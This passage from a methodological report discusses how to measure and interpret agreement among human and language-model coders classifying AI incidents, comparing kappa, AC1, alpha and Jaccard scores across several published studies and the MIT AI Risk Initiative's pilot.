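The same nine disagreements therefore give a kappa of 0.17 and an AC1 of 0.97. The chance term is 0.964 for kappa and 0.036 for AC1. For a yes-or-no question, the two terms always add up to 1 if both coders use the category equally often. When "yes" is rare, kappa's formula counts nearly all the matches as chance, while Gwet's counts almost none. At a 50–50 split, both terms are 0.5 and the scores are the same.

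Gwet's own model can help us decide which score is more useful. Suppose two coders each judge 95% of incidents correctly, whether or not the incident belongs in the category, and make mistakes independently. The table shows what happens to the scores as the category becomes rarer.

| Incidents that truly belong | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Correct "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 95% |
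| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 16% |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, which supports Gwet's complaint that kappa depends on how common the category is. But the last column supports using kappa. In an archive of 1,000 incidents of which 10 truly belong to the category, each coder would find nine or ten of them and wrongly include about 50 others, for a total of about 59. An AC1 of 0.89 describes how well the coders handle a typical incident, which is one outside the category. The low kappa is more useful to anyone who wants to count or read the incidents in the category.

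AC1 is also little help in judging a rare category, because coders who ignore the records can score almost as high as coders who read them. If the annotators had scattered their 3 and 8 "yes" answers over the 300 records at random, their expected agreement would have been 0.964 and AC1 would still have been about 0.96. Gwet's assumption about guessing is doubtful for incident coding too, since an unsure coder will often answer "no" by default instead of tossing a coin.

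A simpler figure deals with the rare category directly. Positive agreement is

2a / (2a + b + c),

the share of all "yes" answers that the other coder matched. It is 68/91 = 0.75 for Access Management and 2/11 = 0.18 for Conflict of Interest Protections. So when one annotator gave a record the conflict label, the other usually didn't. James lists the same ratio under the names F1 and Dice for tasks in which annotators mark passages of text. It has no correction for chance, but chance matches are few when a category is rare. In the conflict category, chance would produce 0.08 joint "yes" answers in 300 records.

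Both raters gave a plus to 118 of Gwet's 125 people. One rater gave a minus to two people and the other gave a minus to five, but they never chose the same person. A score near zero is therefore fair if the study was about the few people with a minus, but not if it was about those with a plus, on whom the raters agreed very well.

The table below matches the scores to the designs a team is likely to have.

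| Design | Main score | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two coders, one unordered category per incident, no gaps | Cohen's kappa or alpha | Each coder's total for each category |
| Two coders, ordered levels, no gaps | Quadratic weighted kappa | The full table of ratings |
| Three or more coders, or missing codes | Alpha, in its ordinal version for ordered levels | The number of codes per incident |
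| Several labels per incident | Jaccard index, mean and pooled | Kappa or alpha for each label |
| A rare category | Positive agreement | Kappa, and AC1 if readers expect it |

### Thresholds and what they are worth

Most published scores come with a label from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. They called a kappa of zero or less "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Krippendorff is stricter, asking for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepting scores down to 0.67 only for tentative conclusions.

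Both are conventions. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary but thought the scale would be a useful guide. No experiment has shown that conclusions become sound at 0.80 or unsound at 0.66.

The adjective also depends on which score the researcher chose. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.57, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.76, which is "substantial". In the conflict category, one score is "slight" and the other is "almost perfect". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1, because they were meant for kappa. To interpret "almost perfect agreement",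 a reader needs to know which score it describes and how common the category was.

James reports a different objection, from researchers who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks. They propose repeating the coding and comparing the results. This would suit intangible harms, which coders can have good reasons to classify differently. A team that has to meet a strict threshold also has a reason to write overly tight rules.

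A threshold is still useful because a team can set it before seeing the results. Without one, people tend to accept whatever score they got. The team should base its threshold on what it will do with the data. If it only wants to list incidents that someone will read again, it can tolerate many wrong inclusions. If it wants to say that one category is 10% larger than another, even an alpha of 0.80 may not be enough.

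### How large a sample is needed

An agreement score from a small sample is a very uncertain estimate. If two coders agree on 7 of 10 incidents, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35% to 93%. With 70 matches in 100 incidents, it runs from about 60% to 79%, and with 700 in 1,000, from about 67% to 73%. The Wilson method, which Popchanovska and colleagues use elsewhere in their study, gives a somewhat narrower interval for 7 in 10, about 40% to 89%, but that is still too wide to tell a good codebook from a bad one.

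Kappa and alpha have no equally simple interval, so researchers usually calculate one by bootstrapping. The software draws incidents at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is the same size as the original. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Hayes and Krippendorff use a similar method but resample pairs of ratings instead of whole items, and they found little to gain from more than about 10,000 repetitions.

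For their newspaper ratings, the interval around the alpha of 0.76 ran from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimated the probability that the true alpha was below a given standard, which was 95% for a standard of 0.80 and about 1% for 0.70. These probabilities are more informative than noting that 0.76 falls between two thresholds, because the team can see how risky it would be to accept the data.

The precision of a category-level score depends mainly on how many incidents at least one annotator placed in the category. For Conflict of Interest Protections, that was only ten of the 300 records in the sample. The annotators agreed on one of the ten, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from below 1% to about 45%. For Access Management they agreed on 34 of 57, with an interval of roughly 46% to 72%. Kappa for the conflict category was 0.17, but a single record could change it substantially. It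 would have been 0.32 if annotator 1 had chosen one of the seven records that only annotator 2 chose, and −0.01 if annotator 1 had missed the one record they agreed on. The 0.17 is evidence that the category needs work, but it is too imprecise to show how badly the category did.

Sample sizes published in other fields should be used with care for the same reason. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of hip and knee implants, calculated that 59 scans were needed to test whether kappa differed from 0.50. If 2% of incidents belong to a category, a random sample of 59 incidents will contain about one from that category.

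### Finding enough rare cases

To estimate a match rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, a team needs about 80 incidents that at least one coder has placed in the category. If coders apply the category to 2% of incidents, finding 80 would take a random sample of about 4,000, and few teams can code that many incidents twice.

The alternative is to sample more of the incidents that probably belong to a rare category. Popchanovska and colleagues had labels from a language model for all 6,893 classified records, and they drew their sample so that each category appeared 10 to 50 times. If a category had fewer than 10 records, they took them all. The model had given the conflict label to only six records, so even taking all of them left few cases on which the annotators could agree or disagree. When a category is this small, the team should either merge it with a neighboring category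 for reporting or publish its cases individually without a rate.

When a team samples incidents by a program's labels, those that belong in a category but that the program missed have only a small chance of selection. The team should therefore also draw incidents at random from those without the label, and include some from categories that coders are likely to confuse with that category. A keyword search or a quick first reading can replace the program. The coders should receive all the incidents in mixed order and not know why any of them is in the sample.

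A sample drawn this way contains too many rare cases, so its scores don't describe the whole database until the team reweights them. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 incidents, and the team draws 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones. Each flagged incident in the sample then represents 2 in the database, and each unflagged one represents 18.

| | Both coders | One coder only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
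| 50 flagged incidents | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 unflagged incidents | 0 | 2 | 48 |
| Estimate for all 1,000 | 60 | 56 | 884 |

Positive agreement falls from 60/72 = 0.83 in the raw sample to 120/176 = 0.68 in the reweighted data. If each coder applied the category in half of the disagreements, kappa falls from 0.74 to 0.65, while percent agreement rises from 88% to 94%. Most of the estimated disagreements come from two unflagged incidents, which is a reason to draw more than 50 unflagged incidents. A team that publishes only the raw scores from an enriched sample will make its rare categories look more reliable than they are.

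### What to report

The confusion table is the most useful thing a team can publish. It shows how often each choice by one coder coincided with each choice by the other. For a yes-or-no category, the table has only four counts. Popchanovska and colleagues printed these counts for all 32 categories, so anyone can calculate AC1 or positive agreement without asking for the data. For a set of exclusive categories, the table also shows which categories coders confuse. In the severity example, 24 of the 30 disagreements are between "low" and "medium", so the team should clarify that boundary first.

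Next to the table, the team should give a score and an interval for each category it plans to count, and say how it chose the sample and how many coders took part. An average is not enough, because one category's score of 0.17 has little effect on a mean over 32 categories. Each coder's totals are also worth printing because readers understand them immediately. For example, annotator 2 would have reported a third more Access Management responses than annotator 1, and more than twice as many conflict-of-interest responses.

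All these figures should come from the codes the coders assigned before they discussed anything. Hayes and Krippendorff add that another team should be able to find similar coders. Two people who wrote the codebook together will probably agree more than two newcomers, so the report should mention if the coders were also the authors.

No agreement score can show whether the coders are right, as James points out. If both misread a definition in the same way, or both believe a company's mistaken account of what went wrong, every score will be 1. To find out how often the codes are correct, the team has to compare at least some of them with better evidence than the coders had, such as the findings of an official investigation published after the news reports.

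## How well human coders have agreed on AI risks and incidents

Published scores for how well people agree when they classify AI incidents range from 0.31, for the severity of harm, to an average of 0.94, for a set of application areas and ethics issues. Some questions are harder than others, but the scores don't reliably rank them by difficulty, because the research teams used different measures of agreement, chose their incidents in different ways and gave their coders different amounts of information.

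### Severity and legal risk

The lowest overall scores come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's June 2026 pilot with two reviewers and ten incidents. Both had backgrounds in AI research. They had to rely on the reports in the AI Incident Database and ignore anything else they knew about a case. The sample contained one incident from each of MIT's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common.

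Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk levels. The severity score covers 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten incidents on ten types of harm each. A reviewer who thinks an incident is serious may raise several of its ratings, so the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 100. Most incidents also cause only a few of the ten harms, so the reviewers probably gave the lowest rating many times, which tends to lower kappa.

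The score for the AI Act rests on only ten ratings, so a single one can change it a lot. Suppose one reviewer rates ten incidents 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 on a four-level scale, and the other rates them 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Weighted kappa is 0.58, but it would be 0.80 if the second reviewer had given the fourth incident a 2 instead of a 4. The pilot's 0.56 could therefore result from either fairly good instructions or poor ones.

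The Initiative scored the other three taxonomies (cause, domain and subdomain) by the share of exact matches, with no correction for chance. For domain and subdomain, changing one code moves this share by ten percentage points. The pilot therefore can't establish whether the reviewers agreed more about an incident's topic than about its severity. The Initiative attributes the disagreements to differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports, and taxonomies that require judgment about severity, causes and regulation.

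### Harm and its causes

Jiao and colleagues provide a firmer comparison because two members of their team coded the same 150 incidents for both harm and cause. They drew the 150 at random from their 1,331 incidents involving children and calculated agreement before the coders discussed anything. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode (the failure most directly involved). Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking incidents where the reports did not confirm that harm had fully occurred but a worst case was plausible.

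As one might expect, coders agreed most about harm and least about speculation about harm, but the gap between harm and failure modes is small. A rough calculation, which assumes that the 150 incidents had the same mix of categories as the full dataset, gives 95% intervals of about 0.64 to 0.82 for harm and 0.58 to 0.76 for failure modes, so another sample of 150 could plausibly reverse the order of those two. The score for the flag is harder to interpret because kappa for a yes-or-no question depends on how often coders answer "yes".

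Jiao and colleagues also report that two distinctions caused the most trouble. The first is between violations of contextual norms and failures to comply with governance rules or regulation, categories that contain 398 and 227 incidents, or 47% of the dataset. For example, they classified Snap's release of a chatbot that discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds as a violation of contextual norms, but another coder could see it as a governance failure. The second is between improper use and malicious use.

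Norm violations and governance failures both belong to a family of deployment failures, and improper and malicious use both belong to a family of misuse. When coders confuse two categories within a family, the family's total doesn't change. The finding that harm to children occurs more often alongside deployment failures and misuse than alongside model defects may therefore be more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 suggests. The ranking of individual failure modes is less reliable, because malicious use comes second with 228 incidents and governance failure third with 227, and a single disputed case could reverse their order.

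Coders can agree much more about causes when they have better information. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu studied 156 high-severity failures in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They used four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two raters tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each. To check the labels, the team had 31 incidents labeled again, about six from each engineer's share. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

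Ranganathan and colleagues report raw agreement of about 90%, which doesn't quite fit the kappa of 0.89. About 60% of all incidents were engine failures. If the sample had a similar mix, 90% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.83, and a kappa of 0.89 would require about 94% agreement, or two disagreements in 31 incidents. The sample may also have included incidents from the pilot, whose labels the raters had already discussed. Even so, agreement was clearly high.

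The engineers had several advantages over people who code news reports. They could read system logs and the company's own postmortems, and they chose from only four broad causes. If an incident had more than one cause, the rulebook required them to pick the one that appeared first in the incident summary. This rule improves agreement because coders don't have to judge which cause mattered most, but the cause they pick may not be the most important one.

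### Responses to incidents

The largest double-coded sample is the 300 records from Popchanovska and colleagues. The two annotators gave identical sets of labels to only 81 of these records (27%). They agreed on 931 of the 1,417 labels that at least one of them gave, a pooled Jaccard index of 0.66. Pooled kappa for the individual labels was 0.76.

Much of the disagreement was about how many labels to give. The published counts add up to 1,083 labels from annotator 1 and 1,265 from annotator 2. Of the 486 labels that only one annotator gave, 334 came from annotator 2. The instructions asked for every label that clearly applied, and annotator 2 seems to have had a lower threshold for "clearly". A few examples of responses that just meet or just miss the standard might have narrowed this gap.

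The annotators and the language model also worked without the rules that Popchanovska and colleagues had written for telling similar categories apart. Both received a prompt that listed the category names and some general instructions. However, the annotators read short lists of actions that a model had extracted from the articles, so they didn't have to find the relevant facts themselves. The scores measure how consistently two people label a prepared list, and they could be lower for people who start from the articles.

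Agreement varied greatly among the 32 categories. The four categories of court, regulatory, financial and market responses all had a kappa of 0.83 or higher and averaged 0.89. The seven categories of governance and oversight averaged 0.63, or 0.71 without the very rare category of conflict-of-interest protections. Journalists are likely to name a lawsuit, a fine or a refund, but annotators have to interpret a company's promise to decide whether it belongs under "risk management" or "safety decision frameworks", and the category names alone don't help much. However, the annotators agreed perfectly on environmental impact management, a governance category that both applied to the same ten records.

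### Two earlier studies

*AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (Wei and Zhou, 2022) reports the highest average agreement, an alpha of 0.94 across 21 categories. Wei and Zhou coded 150 incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, into 13 application areas and eight ethics issues. Alpha was exactly 1 for 12 of the 21 categories.

Wei and Zhou made agreement easier by choosing incidents with detailed information, developing the categories from those same incidents, and doing the coding themselves. The research team met regularly to refine the coding, so the final score may partly reflect those discussions. AI education, smart homes and AI games had perfect scores, but each had only two incidents. If one coder had missed one of the two, alpha for that category would have dropped from 1 to 0.66.

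The exception was AI recruitment, with an alpha of 0.43 in the text and 0.44 in the table. One author placed automated decisions to dismiss employees under recruitment, while the other placed them under AI supervision, the category for monitoring and evaluating workers. The published totals follow the first author's coding, which put ten incidents in recruitment. Alpha would be 0.44 if, for example, the second author had put only three of those ten there. The average alpha of 0.94 doesn't show that one of the totals could depend so heavily on the choice of coder. A sentence in the codebook saying where dismissals belong would probably have prevented the disagreement.

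In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) tested a form for reporting AI security incidents, such as attacks that manipulate a model. Two of the authors first coded 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three authors then tagged five incidents, and their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. They disagreed most about the type of harm, which Bieringer and colleagues attribute to two of the three having much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which there is no standard way to assess. Five incidents are too few to estimate how reliable the form would be for other users.

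### The scores side by side

| Study | Coders | Items coded more than once | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | 2 reviewers | 10 incidents, chosen to cover all domains | Severity of harm; EU AI Act level | Weighted kappa 0.31; 0.56 |
| Jiao and colleagues | 2 team members | 150 of 1,331 incidents, random | Harm category; failure mode; worst-case flag | Alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 |
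| Popchanovska and colleagues | 2 annotators | 300 of 6,893 records, stratified by label | Up to 5 of 32 types of response | Pooled kappa 0.76; pooled Jaccard 0.66 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 5 engineers, then a second labeling | 31 of 156 incidents, random | One of 4 root causes | Kappa 0.89 |
| Wei and Zhou | 2 authors | 150 incidents, chosen for detail | 13 application areas; 8 ethics issues | Average alpha 0.94 |
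| Bieringer and colleagues | 3 authors | 5 incidents | Open tags on a security form | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |

The last column mixes measures that can give very different scores for the same codes. For Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators, simple agreement over all the yes-or-no decisions was 95%, far above both of their scores in the table. The 0.71 for Bieringer and colleagues' security coders is slightly below those annotators' kappa but slightly above their Jaccard index, so which group appears to have agreed more depends on the measure used.

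### Whether topics are easier to code

At a glance, the table suggests that people agree well on what an incident concerns and less well on its severity, cause or legal status. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) divides the main taxonomies into those that classify why an incident occurred and those that classify the harm it produced. If coders consistently agreed less when using one kind, analysts could trust the other kind more.

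The best evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where the same people coded the same incidents, and it is mixed. Jiao and colleagues found slightly higher agreement on harm than on cause, but the difference was within the margin of error. Wei and Zhou found no real difference between application areas and ethics issues, with average alphas of 0.94 and 0.96. Bieringer and colleagues had the most trouble with harm. In the MIT pilot, the legal category had a higher kappa than severity, but one score came from ten ratings and the other from 100.

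Comparisons between studies are weaker still, because several things change at once. Wei and Zhou agreed closely on topics when they coded detailed cases with their own categories, while MIT's reviewers had low agreement on severity when they followed instructions written for a language model. The gap might have been much smaller if the two pairs had swapped tasks. Ranganathan and colleagues got one of the highest agreement scores for cause, which is supposedly difficult to code, but they had internal records that no outside coder could have seen.

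A better explanation for most of these results is that people agree when the source states the answer and disagree when they have to infer it. Reports usually mention whether a car or a chatbot was involved and whether someone sued. They seldom rate the severity of a harm on a fixed scale or discuss whether a system would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. This also explains why some "legal" questions are easy and others are hard. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 0.91 for whether a court or the police had taken action, which is a matter of record, whereas reviewers in the MIT pilot had to apply the law themselves to assign AI Act levels.

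This explanation is also an after-the-fact interpretation of a few studies, but a team could test it directly. The same coders could classify the causes of two groups of incidents, one with published official investigations and one with only news reports. If agreement about cause is much higher in the first group, the difficulty comes from the evidence rather than the concept of cause. Coders would need to work independently and use the same codebook for both groups.

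Agreement tests would be more useful if the coders had not written the scheme, since people who wrote it probably agree more than newcomers would. Jiao and colleagues used members of their own team as coders. Wei and Zhou did their own coding, as did Bieringer and colleagues. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, came closer to outside testing by refining AIAAIC's harm taxonomy with topic experts and crowdsourced annotation. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had language models code 9,001 incidents and compared one model with a single human coder on 100 of them, so the study cannot measure how well people agree with one another.

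### Ordered ratings outside incident databases

Evidence from ratings of other material suggests that using an ordered scale does not by itself explain coders' poor agreement on severity. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), 16 volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on AI models in seven categories of social impact, and a second volunteer repeated 390 of the judgments. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 for the 140 judgments of reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for the 250 judgments of later reports. The two scores matched 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The volunteers were judging what a document contained, so they could look for the relevant passage.

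Experts agreed much less when they had to judge potential harm. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports agreement scores from safety testing of AI for mental health. For the severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation was 0.19 (interval 0.10 to 0.27). This statistic estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings was −0.001 (interval −0.06 to 0.05), which is better described as chance-level agreement. The study treats negative alphas as systematic disagreement, worse than chance, but that description better fits the alpha of −0.20 for professional boundaries and ethical disclaimers.

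In both the mental health study and the MIT pilot, people with relevant backgrounds agreed poorly about severity, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't produce agreement. The two are only loosely comparable, since the mental health experts rated harm that might occur, while the MIT reviewers rated reported incidents. A severity scale based on reported facts, such as whether someone died or needed hospital treatment, should be easier to apply than one based on a general impression. A team can check this in its own pilot before it codes a whole archive.

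Another option is to add raters, but this is expensive. When the mental health researchers averaged the experts' severity ratings, the intraclass correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.41, which matches the formula for averaging three raters. By the same formula, it would take seven raters to reach 0.60, which the study counts as good, and 14 to reach 0.75, which it counts as excellent. Few incident databases could afford that for every case. Averaging also works best when raters make unrelated mistakes. If two experts hold opposite views of what makes a response dangerous, their average may be a moderate rating that neither would defend, so the team should publish the individual ratings as well.

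## Using language models as coders

Few organizations that run incident databases can pay two people to code every incident. The MIT pilot's five taxonomies require 16 ratings per incident: ten for severity, three for causes, and one each for domain, subdomain and EU AI Act level. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its tracker now classifies 1,600 incidents, so having two people rate them all would take 51,200 ratings. CSET's annotators completed nearly 300 incidents in two years.

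The archives are also growing. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 109 new records in the AI Incident Database from February through April 2026 and 148 in the next three months. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 14,530 entries in the OECD's monitor in mid-2026, and by early November the monitor had more than 18,000. Before coding starts, editors of the AI Incident Database decide by hand which incident each new report belongs to, a step that *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes as a bottleneck and a source of inconsistency.

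### From reports to charts

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool behind MIT's tracker as it worked in April 2025. For each incident, the tool sent a Claude model all the raw reports and the taxonomies. The model summarized the incident, listed the reported harms by type, and chose a domain, a subdomain and the causal categories. In response to a second request, it rated the severity of each harm.

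The second request included only the structured list of harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original articles contributed to wrong ratings. This prevents a journalist's outrage from affecting the severity score, but the model also can't rate any harm that the first request missed. For example, if the first summary of the Kenwood false alarm left out the student's fear, the model would have no psychological harm to rate.

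The model also gave a short justification for every decision and a confidence rating reflecting whether the reports contained enough information. The tool stored all of this in a database that feeds the tracker's charts. In early spot-checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, it rates 13 types of harm on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ratings don't distinguish a trivial injury from no injury.

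Stored justifications help readers interpret the codes. *Pentagon and Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Safeguards* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, lists death and violations of rights under harm types. According to the justification, the event is only a hazard because no harm has yet occurred. Anyone who counted entries by type of harm without removing the hazards would include deaths that have not happened.

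Mengesha and colleagues use a model for a narrower task than sorting incidents into a full taxonomy. Their program checks whether each incident matches a specific question, such as how many people self-driving cars injured in a given year. The model labels the subject and the harmful event each as "true", "false" or "indeterminate", and estimates how many instances of the harm the record contains. If the request fails repeatedly for technical reasons, the program also records "indeterminate". A separate code for failed requests would keep a team that copies this design from mistaking software problems for vague reporting.

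### Eight models in the MIT pilot

In the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative had eight models code the ten incidents that its two reviewers had coded, then compared the models' labels with the reviewers' consensus labels. The table shows the models' performance with the original prompt.

| Taxonomy | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models' agreement with the consensus labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | Weighted kappa 0.31 | Several higher; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 by the widest margins |
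| EU AI Act level | Weighted kappa 0.56 | Much lower overall; four of the eight models below zero |
| Cause | Exact matches | All eight higher |
| Domain | Exact matches | Most about the same; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly higher |
| Subdomain | Exact matches | Some lower, by about one incident |

Four models scored below zero, which is worse than chance: Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Two of them were among the strongest on another taxonomy, so a team can't choose a model for one taxonomy based on how well it did on a different one.

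To improve the legal ratings, the Initiative had Opus 4.6 review the models' justifications, particularly where their ratings differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. The Initiative tested each one separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on all five taxonomies.

The Initiative also ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average, Opus 4.6 repeated its ratings 94% of the time and Haiku 4.5 69%. Haiku's good result on severity may therefore depend partly on which run the Initiative happened to score.

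### How hard the test was

The pilot doesn't establish the Initiative's conclusion that models have "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", partly because the Initiative revised the prompt using the same ten incidents on which it scored the result. The clarifications addressed disagreements with the labels for those incidents, so the score was likely to improve even if the new prompt would do no better on other incidents.

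Choosing the best of several prompts adds to the problem. Suppose six prompts each give the right answer for 60% of incidents, and their results are independent. There is about a two in three chance that at least one of them will score 8 or more out of 10. Real prompts for the same model resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but ten incidents are still too few to tell a better prompt from a lucky one. The Initiative plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents to check later versions.

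The standard was also low. On severity, a model only had to match the agreement between two people, a kappa of 0.31. Krippendorff requires more than twice that value on his own measure, alpha, for tentative conclusions. Matching such poor agreement doesn't make a chart of severity trustworthy.

Nor did the models face the same test as the reviewers. The pilot compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with labels that the reviewers had discussed, and those labels should contain fewer mistakes. Suppose two people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, make their mistakes independently, and always settle disagreements correctly. They agree on

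0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of incidents, and their consensus label is wrong only for the 4% on which both were wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, matches the consensus on

0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 68%.

The model would reach the human baseline while making half again as many mistakes as either person.

Comparing each reviewer with the consensus would not be fair either, because the reviewers helped write it. In this example, each reviewer would match the consensus 84% of the time. With three or more coders, a team can compare each person with the average of the others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did this for 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people for the values it expressed. On average, a person's rating was 1.07 points from the mean of the others, while the model's was 0.95 points from the mean of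 all the people. With only two coders, the simplest fair test is to compare the model with each person's original codes.

### Models compared with individual annotators

Popchanovska and colleagues ran that fairer test on their 300 records of responses to AI incidents. They had used GPT-5-mini to label the records, and their two annotators worked without seeing its labels.

| Comparison | Pooled Jaccard index | Pooled kappa | Records with identical labels |
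|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 81 |
| Model and annotator 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 145 |
| Model and annotator 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 165 |

The model agreed with each annotator more than the two annotators agreed with each other. The published counts also imply that it assigned 1,100 labels, including at most 31 that neither annotator chose. This is much better evidence than the MIT pilot's, because the sample is 30 times larger and all three comparisons are between individual coders.

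Agreement was weaker in some categories than overall. The model applied "societal impact assessment" to 18 records, while the annotators applied it to 29 and 38. For denials and defensive responses, the model's kappa with annotator 1 was 0.48, below the 0.60 between the two annotators. Popchanovska and colleagues drew the sample using the model's labels, so the sample is less likely to contain cases that the model missed.

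The test covers only the labeling half of the pipeline. GPT-5-mini had also extracted the lists of actions that everyone labeled, so agreement between annotators and a model doesn't show whether those lists were accurate. When another model checked 375 of the extracted statements against the articles, it judged 86.7% faithful. Most of the others had lost a qualification or an attribution, for example by presenting an allegation as fact, and the errors were concentrated in articles that weren't in English. Nobody measured how many actions the extraction had left out.

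Mengesha and colleagues validated their program on two questions, one about self-driving cars and one about chatbots and self-harm, with three or four human raters for each. The model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other on whether an incident fully matched the question. Average kappa between the model and a person was 0.69 for cars and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 between people. But the model did worse on whether an incident about cars described the right kind of harmful event, with a kappa of 0.51 between the model and a person and 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues call the validation a sanity check. It used one run of one model, and they suspect that one rater may have seen the model's labels.

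A model can also agree with a person about as well as two people agree with each other, yet fail on the cases that people find clear. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, found this with a four-option label. Kappa was 0.52 between the model and a human expert and 0.54 between two people, but on responses where both people had chosen the same option, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. Reducing the four options to two (whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim) raised this to 85.2%. A team that sees this pattern should either report the broader categories or rewrite the definitions of the narrow ones.

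### Consistent errors

A model can score high on self-consistency by giving the same wrong answer every time. Coding a larger archive doesn't reduce the percentage error in the count if the model's error rates and the share of true cases stay the same. If a model finds every true case of a category but wrongly assigns the category to 5% of the other incidents, it adds 45 false cases in an archive of 1,000 incidents with 100 true cases. In an archive of 10,000 with 1,000 true cases, it adds 450, so the count is 45% too high in both.

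The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 governance documents cover each of MIT's risk subdomains. It reports that the model tended to overstate coverage when a document contained language about governance. Nearly every document in such a collection contains such language, so the error would raise many scores at once, and running the model again would not expose it.

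Adding models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US central bank, people and models labeled articles as "hawkish", "dovish" or not relevant. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 among the models and 0.50 among the people. We can't tell from this agreement alone whether the models applied the definitions more carefully or shared a misreading.

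*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models classify 6,639 incidents independently and treated agreement among all three as a sign of confidence. This is a sensible way to find doubtful cases, but all three models can still agree on a wrong classification. The study also reports that its measurements are weaker for the 342 incidents from AIAAIC's news summaries than for the 6,297 from technical security advisories. Most AI incident databases consist of news reports, so good results on security advisories may not hold for them.

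### What models do better

People make consistent errors too. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared three human annotators with three models that used the same detailed definitions of harmful conversations. The models were unanimous more often than the annotators. The paper then examined all 91 cases in which the human majority and the model majority disagreed about a user's intent. Some of the human labels were systematically wrong, because annotators had put conversations in only one related category when the instructions allowed several. When a model's label differs from the consensus label, someone should therefore reread the source before concluding that the model is wrong.

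The strongest reason to use a model is that it can apply one set of rules to a whole archive. Human teams change over the years, and they usually apply a new definition only to the incidents they code afterward. With a model, a team that improves its prompt can recode everything, as the Initiative plans to do with the full AI Incident Database. Mylius adds that recoding can put datasets with incompatible taxonomies into one scheme.

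Models can also give a reason for every code, which human coders seldom have time to do. The reason doesn't prove how the model chose the category, but a reader can check it against the reports. Mylius found that the stored reasons made most of the tool's mistakes understandable. If a model keeps calling systems high-risk because they sound dangerous, the pattern should show in its reasons, and adding one sentence to the prompt may correct hundreds of codes.

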